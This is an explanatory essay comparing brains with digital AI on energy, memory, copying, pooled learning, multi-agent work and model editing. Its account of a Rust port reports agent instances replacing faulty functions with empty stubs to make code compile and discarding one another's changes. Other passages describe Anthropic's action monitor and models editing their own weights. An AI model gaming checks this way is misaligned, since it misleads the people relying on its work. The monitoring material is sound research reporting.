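Physics sets a minimum for one kind of step in a computation, the erasure of a bit. Before erasure a memory cell may hold 0 or 1, and afterwards it holds 0 in either case. The laws of physics don't destroy information, so the difference has to end up in the surroundings, as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least amount:

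E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so 20 watts allows at most 6.7×10²¹ erasures a second. (Sandberg's figure, which Carlsmith cites, is 1.6×10²², because Sandberg used a value per bit less than half as large.) Carlsmith uses this limit as a ceiling on the FLOP/s that the brain's work could require, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because a computer might need many operations to imitate a physical process that uses almost no energy in the brain.

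The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Such a number could come from the sums above. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and discarding both erases up to 16 bits, which takes a minimum of about 5×10⁻²⁰ joules. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses 400,000 times that minimum per operation, but at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s it would use only 4,000 times as much.

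### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a machine of its size. He cares about this because it affects how fast AI could improve after machines match the brain. If hardware could still improve a millionfold at that point, AI might advance rapidly. If the brain is already near the limit, engineers will have made most of the possible gains by the time they match it, and later progress will be slower.

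Cannell adds three energy requirements to Landauer's minimum. First, he says a bit that holds only the minimum energy is useless because heat flips it about half the time. By his figures, cutting errors to 1% takes about 0.1 electronvolts per bit, five times the minimum at room temperature, and high reliability takes about 1 electronvolt, or fifty times the minimum. Second, he estimates that wires use up to 1 electronvolt for every nanometre a bit travels, or roughly a watt for all the brain's wiring. Third, synapses use analogue signals, which represent a value by the number of charged particles. Matching an 8-bit multiplication despite background noise takes about 100,000 particles and some 6,000 electronvolts. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, so he finds little room for improvement.

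*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* answers each point. A reliable bit does need more energy to hold it in place, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only Landauer's minimum has to become heat. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. A machine also doesn't have to multiply with analogue signals, and the thermodynamic minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure.

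Cannell replied that he meant conventional machines, which throw away the energy of each bit they erase. Reversible computers, which recover that energy, may never be practical, and he said hardly anyone is working on them. But he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

The critics are therefore right about the physics. Whether the brain is near a *practical* limit is an engineering question, and Cannell's figures fit ordinary wires fairly well. Electrical capacitance determines the energy lost each time a wire switches, and he notes that his model gives almost exactly the capacitance per metre that a critic calculated for the wires in a chip. But another commenter on *Brain Efficiency* found a case that uses less energy than his limit allows, which makes the limit look more like a description of common practice. Ten-gigabit Ethernet sends data over 100 metres of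 copper with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, while Cannell's model gives a minimum of 10, and 100 for signals at one volt.

The result matters less for AI than the effort spent on the debate might suggest. Cannell estimated that a brain-sized network on graphics chips would use about a kilowatt per running copy, a hundred times as much as the brain. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that is about $880 a year. He also estimated that human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they use, so a machine can use far more energy than a brain and still be cheaper than a worker. One commenter argued that aeroplanes similarly have the advantage over birds, which fly further per calorie, because jet fuel is so much easier to supply.

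### Stored memory

A human brain has 500 to 5,000 times as many synapses as a 200-billion-parameter model has parameters. The gap is smaller when measured in bits. Estimates of what a synapse can store range from a quarter of a bit to about 5 bits. At 5 bits each, the brain's synapses would hold 5×10¹⁴ to 5×10¹⁵ bits. The model holds 3.2×10¹² bits at 16 bits per parameter, so the brain would hold about 160 to 1,600 times as much.

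Neither ratio measures how much knowledge each system stores. A trained parameter may hold far less than 16 bits of useful information. Many synapses serve movement, balance and vision, which a text model doesn't need. An image network can also apply the same small set of weights to every part of a picture, while the brain needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field.

Storage limits machines that try to copy the brain's design. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights in a brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step. Cannell calculates that a single graphics chip from 2021 could do arithmetic fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it.

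Bostrom cites a much lower figure for human memory, about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist) estimated this in 1986 from experiments on how much people take in and can later recall or recognise. A billion bits over 70 years is about 0.7 bits for every waking second, which is plausible given the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister give for behaviour. It is also at least 100,000 times less than the synapses could hold at one bit each. The two figures are compatible because Landauer estimated what people can show they remember, rather than how much their synapses can store. Knowing how to ride a bicycle or recognise a voice uses synapses but adds little to a person's score on a recall test.

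Machines have a clear advantage over brains in exact storage, although a phone's capacity of more than a billion bits does not show that its memory exceeds a person's. A program can save a million documents and return any of them unchanged, and a language model can search such a store. The model's own parameters do not guarantee exact recall, so it may reproduce a famous poem perfectly and misquote an obscure one.

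### Working memory and context windows

Bostrom estimates that human working memory holds four or five items at once. A language model's context window, the text it can take into account while producing the next token, can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens. Dividing the second number by the first would suggest an advantage of tens of thousands to one.

A model's context window can't be compared directly with human working memory because the units are too different. An item in working memory can be anything the person has learned to treat as a whole. A beginner sees a chess position as a couple of dozen separate pieces, but an expert sees a few familiar formations, and describing one of them may take hundreds of tokens. A context window is more like a document open on a desk, which a person can also consult, but only one passage at a time. A model may also hold a text in its context window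 without using it well. A useful test is to hide several facts in a long document and ask a question that depends on all of them. On this task, a model has a real advantage over a reader without notes and a smaller one over a reader with a search function and several hours.

### Reliability and fatigue

Transistors are far more reliable than the parts of a brain. When a spike arrives at a release site in a synapse, the chance that the site releases any neurotransmitter ranges from below 10% to above 90%. Cannell estimates that a graphics chip built from the smallest transistors physics allows, each switching a single electron, would still make only about two logic errors a month at normal voltage.

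The brain compensates for unreliable neurons by using many of them. Carlsmith cites a finding that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons can often be described with about ten variables, so the group can tolerate many misfires by individual cells. Brains can also survive severe damage. In a study of patients who had half the brain removed or disconnected to stop seizures, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 tested before and after surgery.

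A large computer can have frequent hardware failures even when each chip is reliable. If each of 100,000 chips breaks down once in five years on average, about 55 fail each day, so the operators need spare machines and saved copies of the work. Component error rates also don't show how often a system's answers are wrong, because a language model can do all its arithmetic correctly and still state something false.

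A machine doesn't get tired, so it can work at the same quality for all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. The person also needs energy during the other 128 hours, so a body that averages 100 watts all week uses the equivalent of 420 watts for each hour at work. That is much closer to the chip's 700 watts than the brain's 20 watts is.

### Growing beyond the skull

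Human brains have to fit through the birth canal, run on the energy a body can supply, and stay cool. Cannell thinks the brain could be a tenth of its present radius, or less, if heat were not a problem. His critics reply that this limit comes from the body, and that computer designers face a different one because pumped water can carry heat from a small machine to a large radiator.

A data centre can grow by adding chips. Suppose one has a gigawatt of electricity, the output of a large power station, and each chip needs 1,400 watts, including cooling and other equipment. It can run about 700,000 chips, for a total of 7×10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that equals the arithmetic of 700,000 brains, or between 7,000 and 70 million across Carlsmith's range. The same gigawatt would power 50 million actual brains. Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. If one brain-sized network takes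 up about a thousand chips, as Cannell estimates, the data centre can hold only about 700 different networks, though it could run many copies of each.

None of these totals measures intelligence, because more hardware helps only when the software can use it. An elephant has about 250 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a person. Cannell reports that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that people rely on for reasoning, compared with 20 billion in humans.

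## Working out what copying and shared learning add

A data centre with room for only a few hundred different brain-sized networks can still run many copies of each, because a trained network is a file. The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes up 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An operator can send it to another site in 32 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Software can check every bit, so the copy has exactly the same parameters as the original.

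Nobody can do this with a brain, because no instrument can read the strength of every synapse in a living person or set another person's synapses to match. Even a perfect reading would be of little use, because no two brains have the same neurons connected in the same way, so a synapse in one has no exact counterpart in another.

Each new person therefore has to learn everything from the start. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that an operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully developed copy of the newest version, while humans need nine months to produce a baby. They think that if the copies earn enough to pay for more hardware, the number of digital minds could grow exponentially or faster until some other constraint stops it.

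### Mortal and digital computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's neural networks, observes in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that digital computers need a lot of power and very precise manufacture, but that this lets the same model run on physically different machines. A network can instead learn on low-power analog hardware. If a voltage stands for a neuron's activity and the conductance of a component stands for a weight, the current through the component is the product of the two. Currents that meet on one wire add up, so the hardware multiplies and adds without the switching that a digital circuit needs.

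Manufacturing leaves small differences between analog chips. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a learning algorithm can compensate for the irregularities of its own chip, but the resulting network then suits only that chip. Hinton calls such computation "mortal" because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. A newer analog machine can learn to imitate the outputs of an older one, which is roughly what happens in education, but Hinton describes this process as slow and painful.

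On this account, a machine can't easily have both the brain's low energy use and exact copying. Anyone who forecasts a machine with both advantages has to explain how it would get them. Analog hardware also lacks a good way to learn. Digital networks use backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error. Hinton says it scales much better than anything researchers have found for analog machines.

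Hinton often says that digital copies do exactly the same thing. A physicist's article in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), objects that only the stored files are identical. When many processors work in parallel, small differences in hardware and rounding can change the results. The objection is correct but matters little for shared learning. To share what they learn, copies need parameters that match closely enough for a change in one to have the same effect in another, and a difference in the last decimal place doesn't prevent that.

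### How copies pool what they learn

Developers already use copies this way when they train a large model. They give each copy a different batch of text, and each copy computes the changes to every parameter that would reduce its own errors. The machines average these changes and apply the average to every copy, so the copies are identical when the next batch starts.

The OhmyNews article asks what happens when one copy's data would lower a weight and another's would raise it. During training, the copies' changes are averaged, which gives the change a single machine would have calculated from all the batches. Averaging becomes less reliable when copies train separately for a long time, because the same weight can come to play a different role in each.

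Pooling lets AI systems read far more than a person could. A person who read ten tokens a second for eight hours a day would take about 140,000 years, or 2,000 lifetimes, to read 15 trillion tokens. That fits Hinton's claim that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, at least if learning is measured by the amount of text read.

Hinton also compares how fast copies and people can pass on what they know. In a clip transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes. A speaker would need about 800 years to convey that much at 39 bits a second, Zheng and Meister's figure for speech.

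That comparison greatly exaggerates how much the copies learn from each other. Two copies with the same parameters would make the same change after reading the same text, so one could send the other the text instead of the update. A million tokens of text is about four million characters, or roughly four million bits at one bit per character. The trillion-bit update can't contain more information about the text than the text itself. A narrator could read the million tokens aloud in about 77 hours.

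The update mainly saves the work of learning. After 77 hours the listener has heard the text once and may remember little of it. A copy that receives an update has whatever skill the update contains, without the practice a student still needs after listening to a violin lesson.

### How many instances a training cluster can run

Training a model takes so much computation that anyone who has just done it has enough hardware, owned or rented, to run a great many copies of the model, and the number can be worked out with a short calculation.

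To predict one token, a model with N parameters does about 2N FLOP. Training must also work out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about 4N more, so the total is 6N per token. A training run on D tokens therefore takes 6ND FLOP, and a cluster that finishes in T seconds works at 6ND/T FLOP/s. If the same cluster then generates text at 2N FLOP per token, its output is:

tokens per second = (6ND/T) ÷ 2N = 3D/T

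The size of the model cancels out. If training used 1.5×10¹³ tokens and took 100 days (8.64×10⁶ seconds), the cluster can generate 5.2 million tokens a second, enough to run about 100,000 instances at 50 tokens a second each. If the developers had used twice as much hardware and finished training in 50 days, they could run about 200,000.

Chips usually do less useful arithmetic when they generate text than when they train, but the formula assumes they do the same amount. Training the 200-billion-parameter model on this much text takes 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP, which keeps about 5,200 chips busy for 100 days if each has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and achieves 40% of it. Suppose the operator then divides the chips into 650 groups of eight, with 80 gigabytes of memory per chip. At one byte per parameter, the model fills 200 of a group's 640 gigabytes. Each instance needs its own memory for the intermediate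 results it keeps for every token in its context. If a long context takes 10 gigabytes, the other 440 gigabytes hold 44 instances, and the whole cluster holds 28,600.

Speed also falls short. Each chip reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so a group needs 24 milliseconds to read its full memory once, which limits each instance to about 42 tokens a second. The cluster then produces 1.2 million tokens a second in total, less than a quarter of what the formula gives. Shorter contexts would leave room for more instances.

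Instances also spend time waiting for programs to finish, and the developer will probably want much of the cluster for training the next model. But a large company may own several times the hardware it used for any one training run. The 100,000 is best treated as an order-of-magnitude figure for what one such cluster could do if it ran nothing else.

### What one instance learns and the others don't

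In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom goes further than pooled training. He imagines a billion copies of a program regularly synchronising their databases, so that every copy knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour.

Language models in ordinary use don't work like this, as the OhmyNews article stresses. Their parameters stay fixed between versions. When a chatbot seems to learn from its user, the software is only saving earlier conversations and adding them to the context. An instance that spends a day finding out why a program crashes can use the answer while that answer stays in its context. Another instance with the same parameters, given the same program the next morning, has to find the cause itself.

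Instances can leave notes for one another, but a large group could write more than any one instance could read. If 100,000 instances each wrote 1,000 tokens an hour, they would produce 100 million tokens, hundreds of times more than fits in a context of a few hundred thousand tokens. At 10,000 tokens a second, an instance would need almost three hours to read one hour's notes. It would have to search them instead, and it might not know there was anything to search for.

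Training the notes into the parameters would take little computation. The cluster in the example processed 1.7 million tokens a second during training, so it could get through 100 million in about a minute. Deciding which notes are right is harder, because a mistake would reach every copy as easily as a discovery. So is testing that the change hasn't damaged something else. Bostrom's hourly synchronisation is possible in principle, but at present the interval between updates is closer to the time between model versions.

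Sharing by text may still be enough for a small group. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test in which nine agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety research. (An agent is an instance that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and posted their findings on a common forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But the agents worked far more hours than the people, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of the result came from the forum.

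### Common goals and common errors

Bostrom calls a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a single goal a "copy clan". He expects such a group to avoid a weakness of human organisations, where it is almost impossible to give many people exactly the same purpose.

Identical parameters don't guarantee a common goal. Two copies of a chess program playing each other have the same code but opposite aims. Copies of a language model will agree if each works for the success of the whole project, but they may get in each other's way if each works for a high score on its own part. Whether they share a goal depends largely on the instructions an operator gives each instance and on whether training has produced goals that refer to the individual copy.

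Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, which matters when one checks another's work. Suppose a reviewer misses a fraction p of faults. If the mistakes of two reviewers have a correlation ρ, the chance that both miss a given fault is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are uncorrelated, together they miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 they miss 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 they miss 10%, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. An organisation that replaces a varied group of reviewers with a thousand copies of the best one could therefore catch fewer faults. Giving the copies different information or instructions should lower the correlation, though it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

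### Teams against single agents at equal cost

Many researchers have reported that several agents working together give better answers than one. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, suspect that the teams often did better because they used more computation. They base their argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem that says processing a message can't add information about its source. If one agent reads a set of documents and sends a summary to a second, the second can't learn more about the documents than the summary contains. A single agent that made perfect use of its context wouldn't lose information this way.

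If the argument is right, teams should catch up when a single agent uses its context badly or when the team gets more computation. Tran and Kiela tested three families of models on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving single agents and teams equal budgets of reasoning tokens. They concluded that extra computation and context effects explain many of the reported advantages of teams better than team structure does.

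Another experiment supports the same conclusion. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares one agent with a team of agents in separate roles, after an automatic search for better versions of both. With the same number of calls to the model, the single agent's score rose by 0.097 and the team's by 0.112, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). When the researchers let the team use two to three times as much computation, it tied with the single agent at 0.739.

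The results aren't uniform. *PACE* (2026), which reanalyses published comparisons, includes one exception in which two kinds of team beat self-consistency by 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points at comparable cost. In self-consistency, one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. Another group of researchers found that teams beat self-consistency in only 25% of comparisons. This figure somewhat understates how well the teams did, because the researchers reported only the best score they had observed for self-consistency.

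Self-consistency is also a way to use copies, since many instances can produce the answers at once. These studies therefore mostly test whether copies do better when they talk to each other or take different roles. They also hold compute equal, so they don't measure the most obvious benefit of more copies, which is finishing sooner.

### The Bun port

A large programming job from May 2026 shows that benefit and what it takes to get it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so this is an insider's account of his employer's product.

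Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Over 11 days he ran about 50 workflows, which are scripts that hand tasks to instances and collect the results. At the peak, 64 instances worked at once. They worked in sets of four, with one writing, two reviewing and one applying the corrections, so only 16 were producing first versions.

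The first full draft didn't run, and at one stage the instances had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. Sumner merged the new version once it passed Bun's entire test suite on all six platforms. The suite makes over a million checks. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the same job, but this estimate is untested.

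The instances had the same goal but still undid each other's work. About two minutes into the main run, one instance issued a command that set aside the uncommitted changes in the shared folder. Another restored changes, and then another command discarded them. Giving every instance its own folder would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands and used four folders. Even then, one slow search could freeze the disk for minutes. Copies that share a goal don't argue about what to do, but they still need rules for sharing files and machines.

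They also shared a mistake. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, instances began replacing faulty functions with empty ones. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within hours. Copies may repeat an error many times, but one correction can fix it in all of them, which is rarely true of a human workforce.

The reviewers saw only the proposed change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. They caught many serious faults, including places where the program would have used memory it had already freed. So a copy can usefully check another copy's work if it starts from a different context. Still, 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did, got past both the reviewers and the tests. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust removed a check from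 the released version along with a necessary step written inside it. We would expect this pattern if the copies shared a blind spot, but human reviewers might have missed the same faults.

We can roughly check the instance calculation against Sumner's token counts. The job produced 690 million output tokens in 11 days, or about 730 a second. That is about 11 a second for each of 64 instances, compared with the 50 assumed earlier, though fewer than 64 may have been running at times, in which case each was faster. The instances also read 5.9 billion new input tokens, nearly nine for each one they wrote, and reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. With the same mix of reading and writing, the cluster that could in theory generate 5.2 million tokens a second would write only about 550,000.

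One instance working at the same average pace would have needed 64 times as long, about 700 days. The job was unusually easy to divide, since it came in 1,448 files with an existing program to imitate and tests that didn't depend on the language. Anthropic reports that its developers translated ten code packages, of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, in one month, and these too were programs that already worked. Work with no finished example to copy and no quick test of success may gain much less from extra instances.

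### Thirty thousand agents

Anthropic now runs far more agents than the Bun port used. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports, from the company's own figures, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. That is within a factor of four of the 100,000 in the calculation, but it doesn't confirm the calculation, because the count doesn't show how much hardware the agents had or how fast they worked. At the average pace of the Bun port, they would together write about 340,000 tokens a second.

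Checking at this scale is mostly automatic. A monitoring program checks every action before the agent carries it out. In a sample of more than a billion decisions from August, it blocked about one in 47,000. It also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of those reach a person, or one a week for every 600 agents.

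## Comparing how minds learn and how they can be changed

One correction can reach every copy of a model, but someone first has to work out what to change. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom gives the example of an emulated brain, where a researcher could add neurons to one area of the cortex, or make the existing ones more excitable, and see what happened. Sotala imagines copying a mind thousands of times, changing each copy differently, testing them all over a long period and deleting the ones that got worse.

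The developer of a language model can overwrite any of its parameters, but the parameters aren't labeled, and one skill usually depends on a great many of them.

### Ways to change a trained model

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. Gradient descent determines how the parameters change, so the developer needs examples but doesn't need to know what each parameter does. A version called LoRA needs less memory and computation because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

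Fact editing targets one statement at a time. The usual methods treat a table of parameters W in a middle layer as a lookup, where a list of numbers k that stands for a subject (the Eiffel Tower, say) produces a list v that stands for what the model knows about it. To make the subject k* produce a new value v*, the simplest change is:

ΔW = (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ ÷ (k*ᵀk*)

Multiplying this by k* gives exactly the correction needed. But any other subject k also receives a share of the correction, equal to k*ᵀk ÷ k*ᵀk*, which measures how much the two lists overlap. One edit with a 1% overlap does no harm, but after a thousand such edits in random directions, the disturbances add up to about a third of a full correction (0.01 × √1000), and to more if they line up. Published methods choose ΔW more carefully to protect common inputs, but overlap is still their basic problem.

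Steering changes a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers compare hidden states for texts with and without some feature, such as politeness, and take the difference as a direction. They then add or subtract a multiple of this direction while the model writes, and the model behaves as before once they stop.

Developers can also give a model tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or a file of notes, without changing its network. This can't damage what the model has learned, but the model has to use the tools well.

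### How well edits work and what they damage

*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 ways of giving new medical facts to five small models of 4 or 8 billion parameters. Each of the 283 facts, all from 2025 or later, stated how one cancer treatment compared with another. The researchers added the facts in 48 weekly batches and then asked about each one in several ways. The table gives the change in score in percentage points.

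| Method | Original question | Reworded | Treatments swapped | Free-form comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMOIR, which stores edits in an added memory | +60 | +51 | +14 | −1 |
| Further training (average) | +49 | +36 | +19 | about 0 |
| Keyword search for documents | +11 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

No method helped much when the models had to use a fact in reasoning or in recommending a treatment. A model could correctly report that one treatment was inferior to another and then give advice that did not reflect this. Two methods that write facts directly into the parameters did even worse, losing up to 59 points on the free-form comparisons and damaging neighbouring facts and general abilities.

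When Thede and colleagues put the correct evidence into the context, scores rose by 20 to 50 points on every kind of question, so the questions weren't simply too hard. For a single fact, then, giving the model a document currently works better than editing its parameters, provided that the search finds the document. Keyword search ranked the right document in its top three results only about 40% of the time.

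Editing a model can cause damage that the usual tests miss. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to a 7-billion-parameter model with a cautious form of LoRA. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed the same to four decimal places. But when it had to answer from retrieved documents, some of them outdated or misleading, its accuracy on facts that nobody had edited fell from 59% to 47%. Every question came with conflicting documents, so the loss in ordinary use would probably be smaller. In three of the five combinations of model and editing method, the MMLU score fell to guessing level, while tests of the edits themselves still showed complete success.

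Newer methods may do better. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports that edited models kept stable results on six general tests and predicted ordinary text only slightly worse after 1,000 edits than after 200. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports nearly unchanged abilities after 500 edits, while two rival methods fell to almost zero on three language tests after 100 edits. But in both cases the developers tested their own methods. AlphaEdit was also designed to protect unrelated knowledge, and it was among the methods that fell to guessing level in Anand's test.

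A small edit to a model's parameters can achieve a lot when a fault has a single cause. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a small model's mathematics by changing its parameters without training. Astra changed 0.016% of them, and the model's score on a set of 500 problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Before the edit, the model had been repeating the same reasoning until it reached its length limit. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, 93% of its answers hit that limit before the edit and 33% after it. The edit reduced the repetition but taught the model no new mathematics. The same approach brought no significant gain in another small model that rarely got stuck, because its errors in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause.

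Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that this edit amounts to steering built permanently into the parameters. It pushes the hidden state along one fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current state. They also pointed out that the prompt had mentioned repetition as a possible problem, so Astra didn't have to discover it unaided.

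Models have also started to edit themselves. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and let it test its changes. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. Smaller models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, broke themselves. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication and noted that each session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate.

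### Why seeing is easy and geometry is hard

Recognising a cup on a table takes an enormous amount of computation, yet people do it effortlessly while struggling with textbook geometry problems. Bostrom attributes this difference to the brain's dedicated machinery for vision, which works automatically and requires no attention. The brain has nothing comparable for geometry, so people have to use slow, general-purpose thinking. A digital mind with dedicated machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy would have a large advantage in those fields.

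Sotala's example of such a module is a "codic cortex" for programming, an idea he takes from Yudkowsky. Human vision picks out features that stay the same when conditions change, so a blue object still looks blue in yellow or red light. A codic cortex would do the same for code. It would perceive two programs that compute the Fibonacci numbers as the same thing, even if one used a loop and the other repeatedly called itself.

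Trained models show some of the specialised skill that Bostrom predicted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement claims a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and the best results yet in software engineering. But models can fail to recognise things people see at a glance. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) covers research on videos of stroke patients, where even sophisticated models can struggle to describe how a hand moves and what it does with an object.

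This is close to the reverse of the human pattern, but it arose differently from how Bostrom imagined. The developers trained a general network heavily on mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answers, and the network acquired the skill without anyone building a geometry module. We can't tell from test scores whether the network formed something like a module inside itself.

Astra's ability to read raw parameters looks more like a new sense. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra no tools and showed it the 17,253 weights of a small network, and it identified the game the network had learned to play. People can't do this by looking at the numbers. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*) that the ability probably emerged only because Astra's training had covered earlier human-led experiments of the same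 kind.

Developers can also add software around a network. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when it used the test's default software, and 99.9% when it used software from OpenAI. OpenAI's software keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The network was the same in both cases, so the 37-point gain apparently came from better working memory.

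### Replacing the algorithm

To show how much better algorithms can help, Sotala notes that computers became about 43 million times faster at a standard production-planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He expects that a digital mind could likewise find a slow routine in itself and replace it with a better one.

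Replacing an algorithm is easy in an ordinary program, where a routine has a defined job and the rest of the program depends only on its result. The methods a language model has learned have no such boundaries. Engineers often speed up the arithmetic that runs the network, but a new design or learning method usually means training a new model. Khurram Javed, who works on a learning method meant to prevent forgetting, says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that developers couldn't simply apply it to an existing model and would have to train one from scratch. For now, digital minds benefit from better algorithms mostly when developers train new models.

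### How much text a person needs

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. Suppose a child hears or reads language for three hours a day at 160 words a minute, the pace of a narrated presentation. That is 28,800 words a day, or about 190 million by the age of 18. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets about 11 trillion words, roughly 60,000 times as many. The assumption of three hours could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but even if the child got three times as many words, the model would still get about 20,000 times more.

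Children learn from much more than words. Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensing cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, or 6×10¹⁷ bits over 18 years of 16-hour waking days. Fifteen trillion tokens contain about 6×10¹³ bits, at four bits per token, so on this measure the child receives 10,000 times more data than the model, though most of what the eye transmits is repetitive. Other senses may explain how children learn about objects and space, but vision can't be what makes their language learning so efficient, because children born blind also learn to speak.

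Another reply is that the genome shapes the brain before any learning begins, so children don't start from nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, suggests that languages are easier for young children partly for this reason. He adds that children put in a lot of effort, often inefficiently, such as by watching the same programmes over and over. A count of different words would not include this repetition.

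Models also learn much more than a child does. The 11 trillion words cover law, medicine, dozens of languages and a large share of the world's published code, which no person could learn from 190 million words. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy points out that training compresses 15 trillion tokens into perhaps 70 billion parameters, leaving only a hazy recollection of the text. Mowshowitz doubts that the compression is so dramatic, since most tokens contain little new information. The raw ratio of word counts therefore exaggerates the brain's advantage, though nobody knows by how much.

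Training models on about as many words as a child encounters gives a fairer comparison. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words, which is within the range a child might encounter by early adolescence. In the first year, the winning entries scored higher on the organisers' tests than models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly measured grammar and basic language understanding, so the result suggests that the additional text mainly provides knowledge and other skills. In the second year, entries that used more computation tended to do better. More processing, such as going over the same text many times, can evidently make up for some of the missing text. But nobody has trained a model to do the work of a lawyer or an engineer using only 100 million words.

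### Why new training erases old skills

A person can learn Spanish at forty without forgetting how to drive. A network may lose old skills quickly if its developers train it only on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Gradient descent shows why. Let g_new be the gradient of the error on the new task, which points in the direction that increases that error fastest. A training step of size η moves the parameters by −η g_new. The error on an old task, with gradient g_old, then changes by approximately:

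change in old error ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their dot product is positive and learning the new task improves performance on the old one. If they point in opposing directions, error on the old task rises, and nothing in the new data corrects it. Pretraining mostly avoids this because each batch mixes many subjects.

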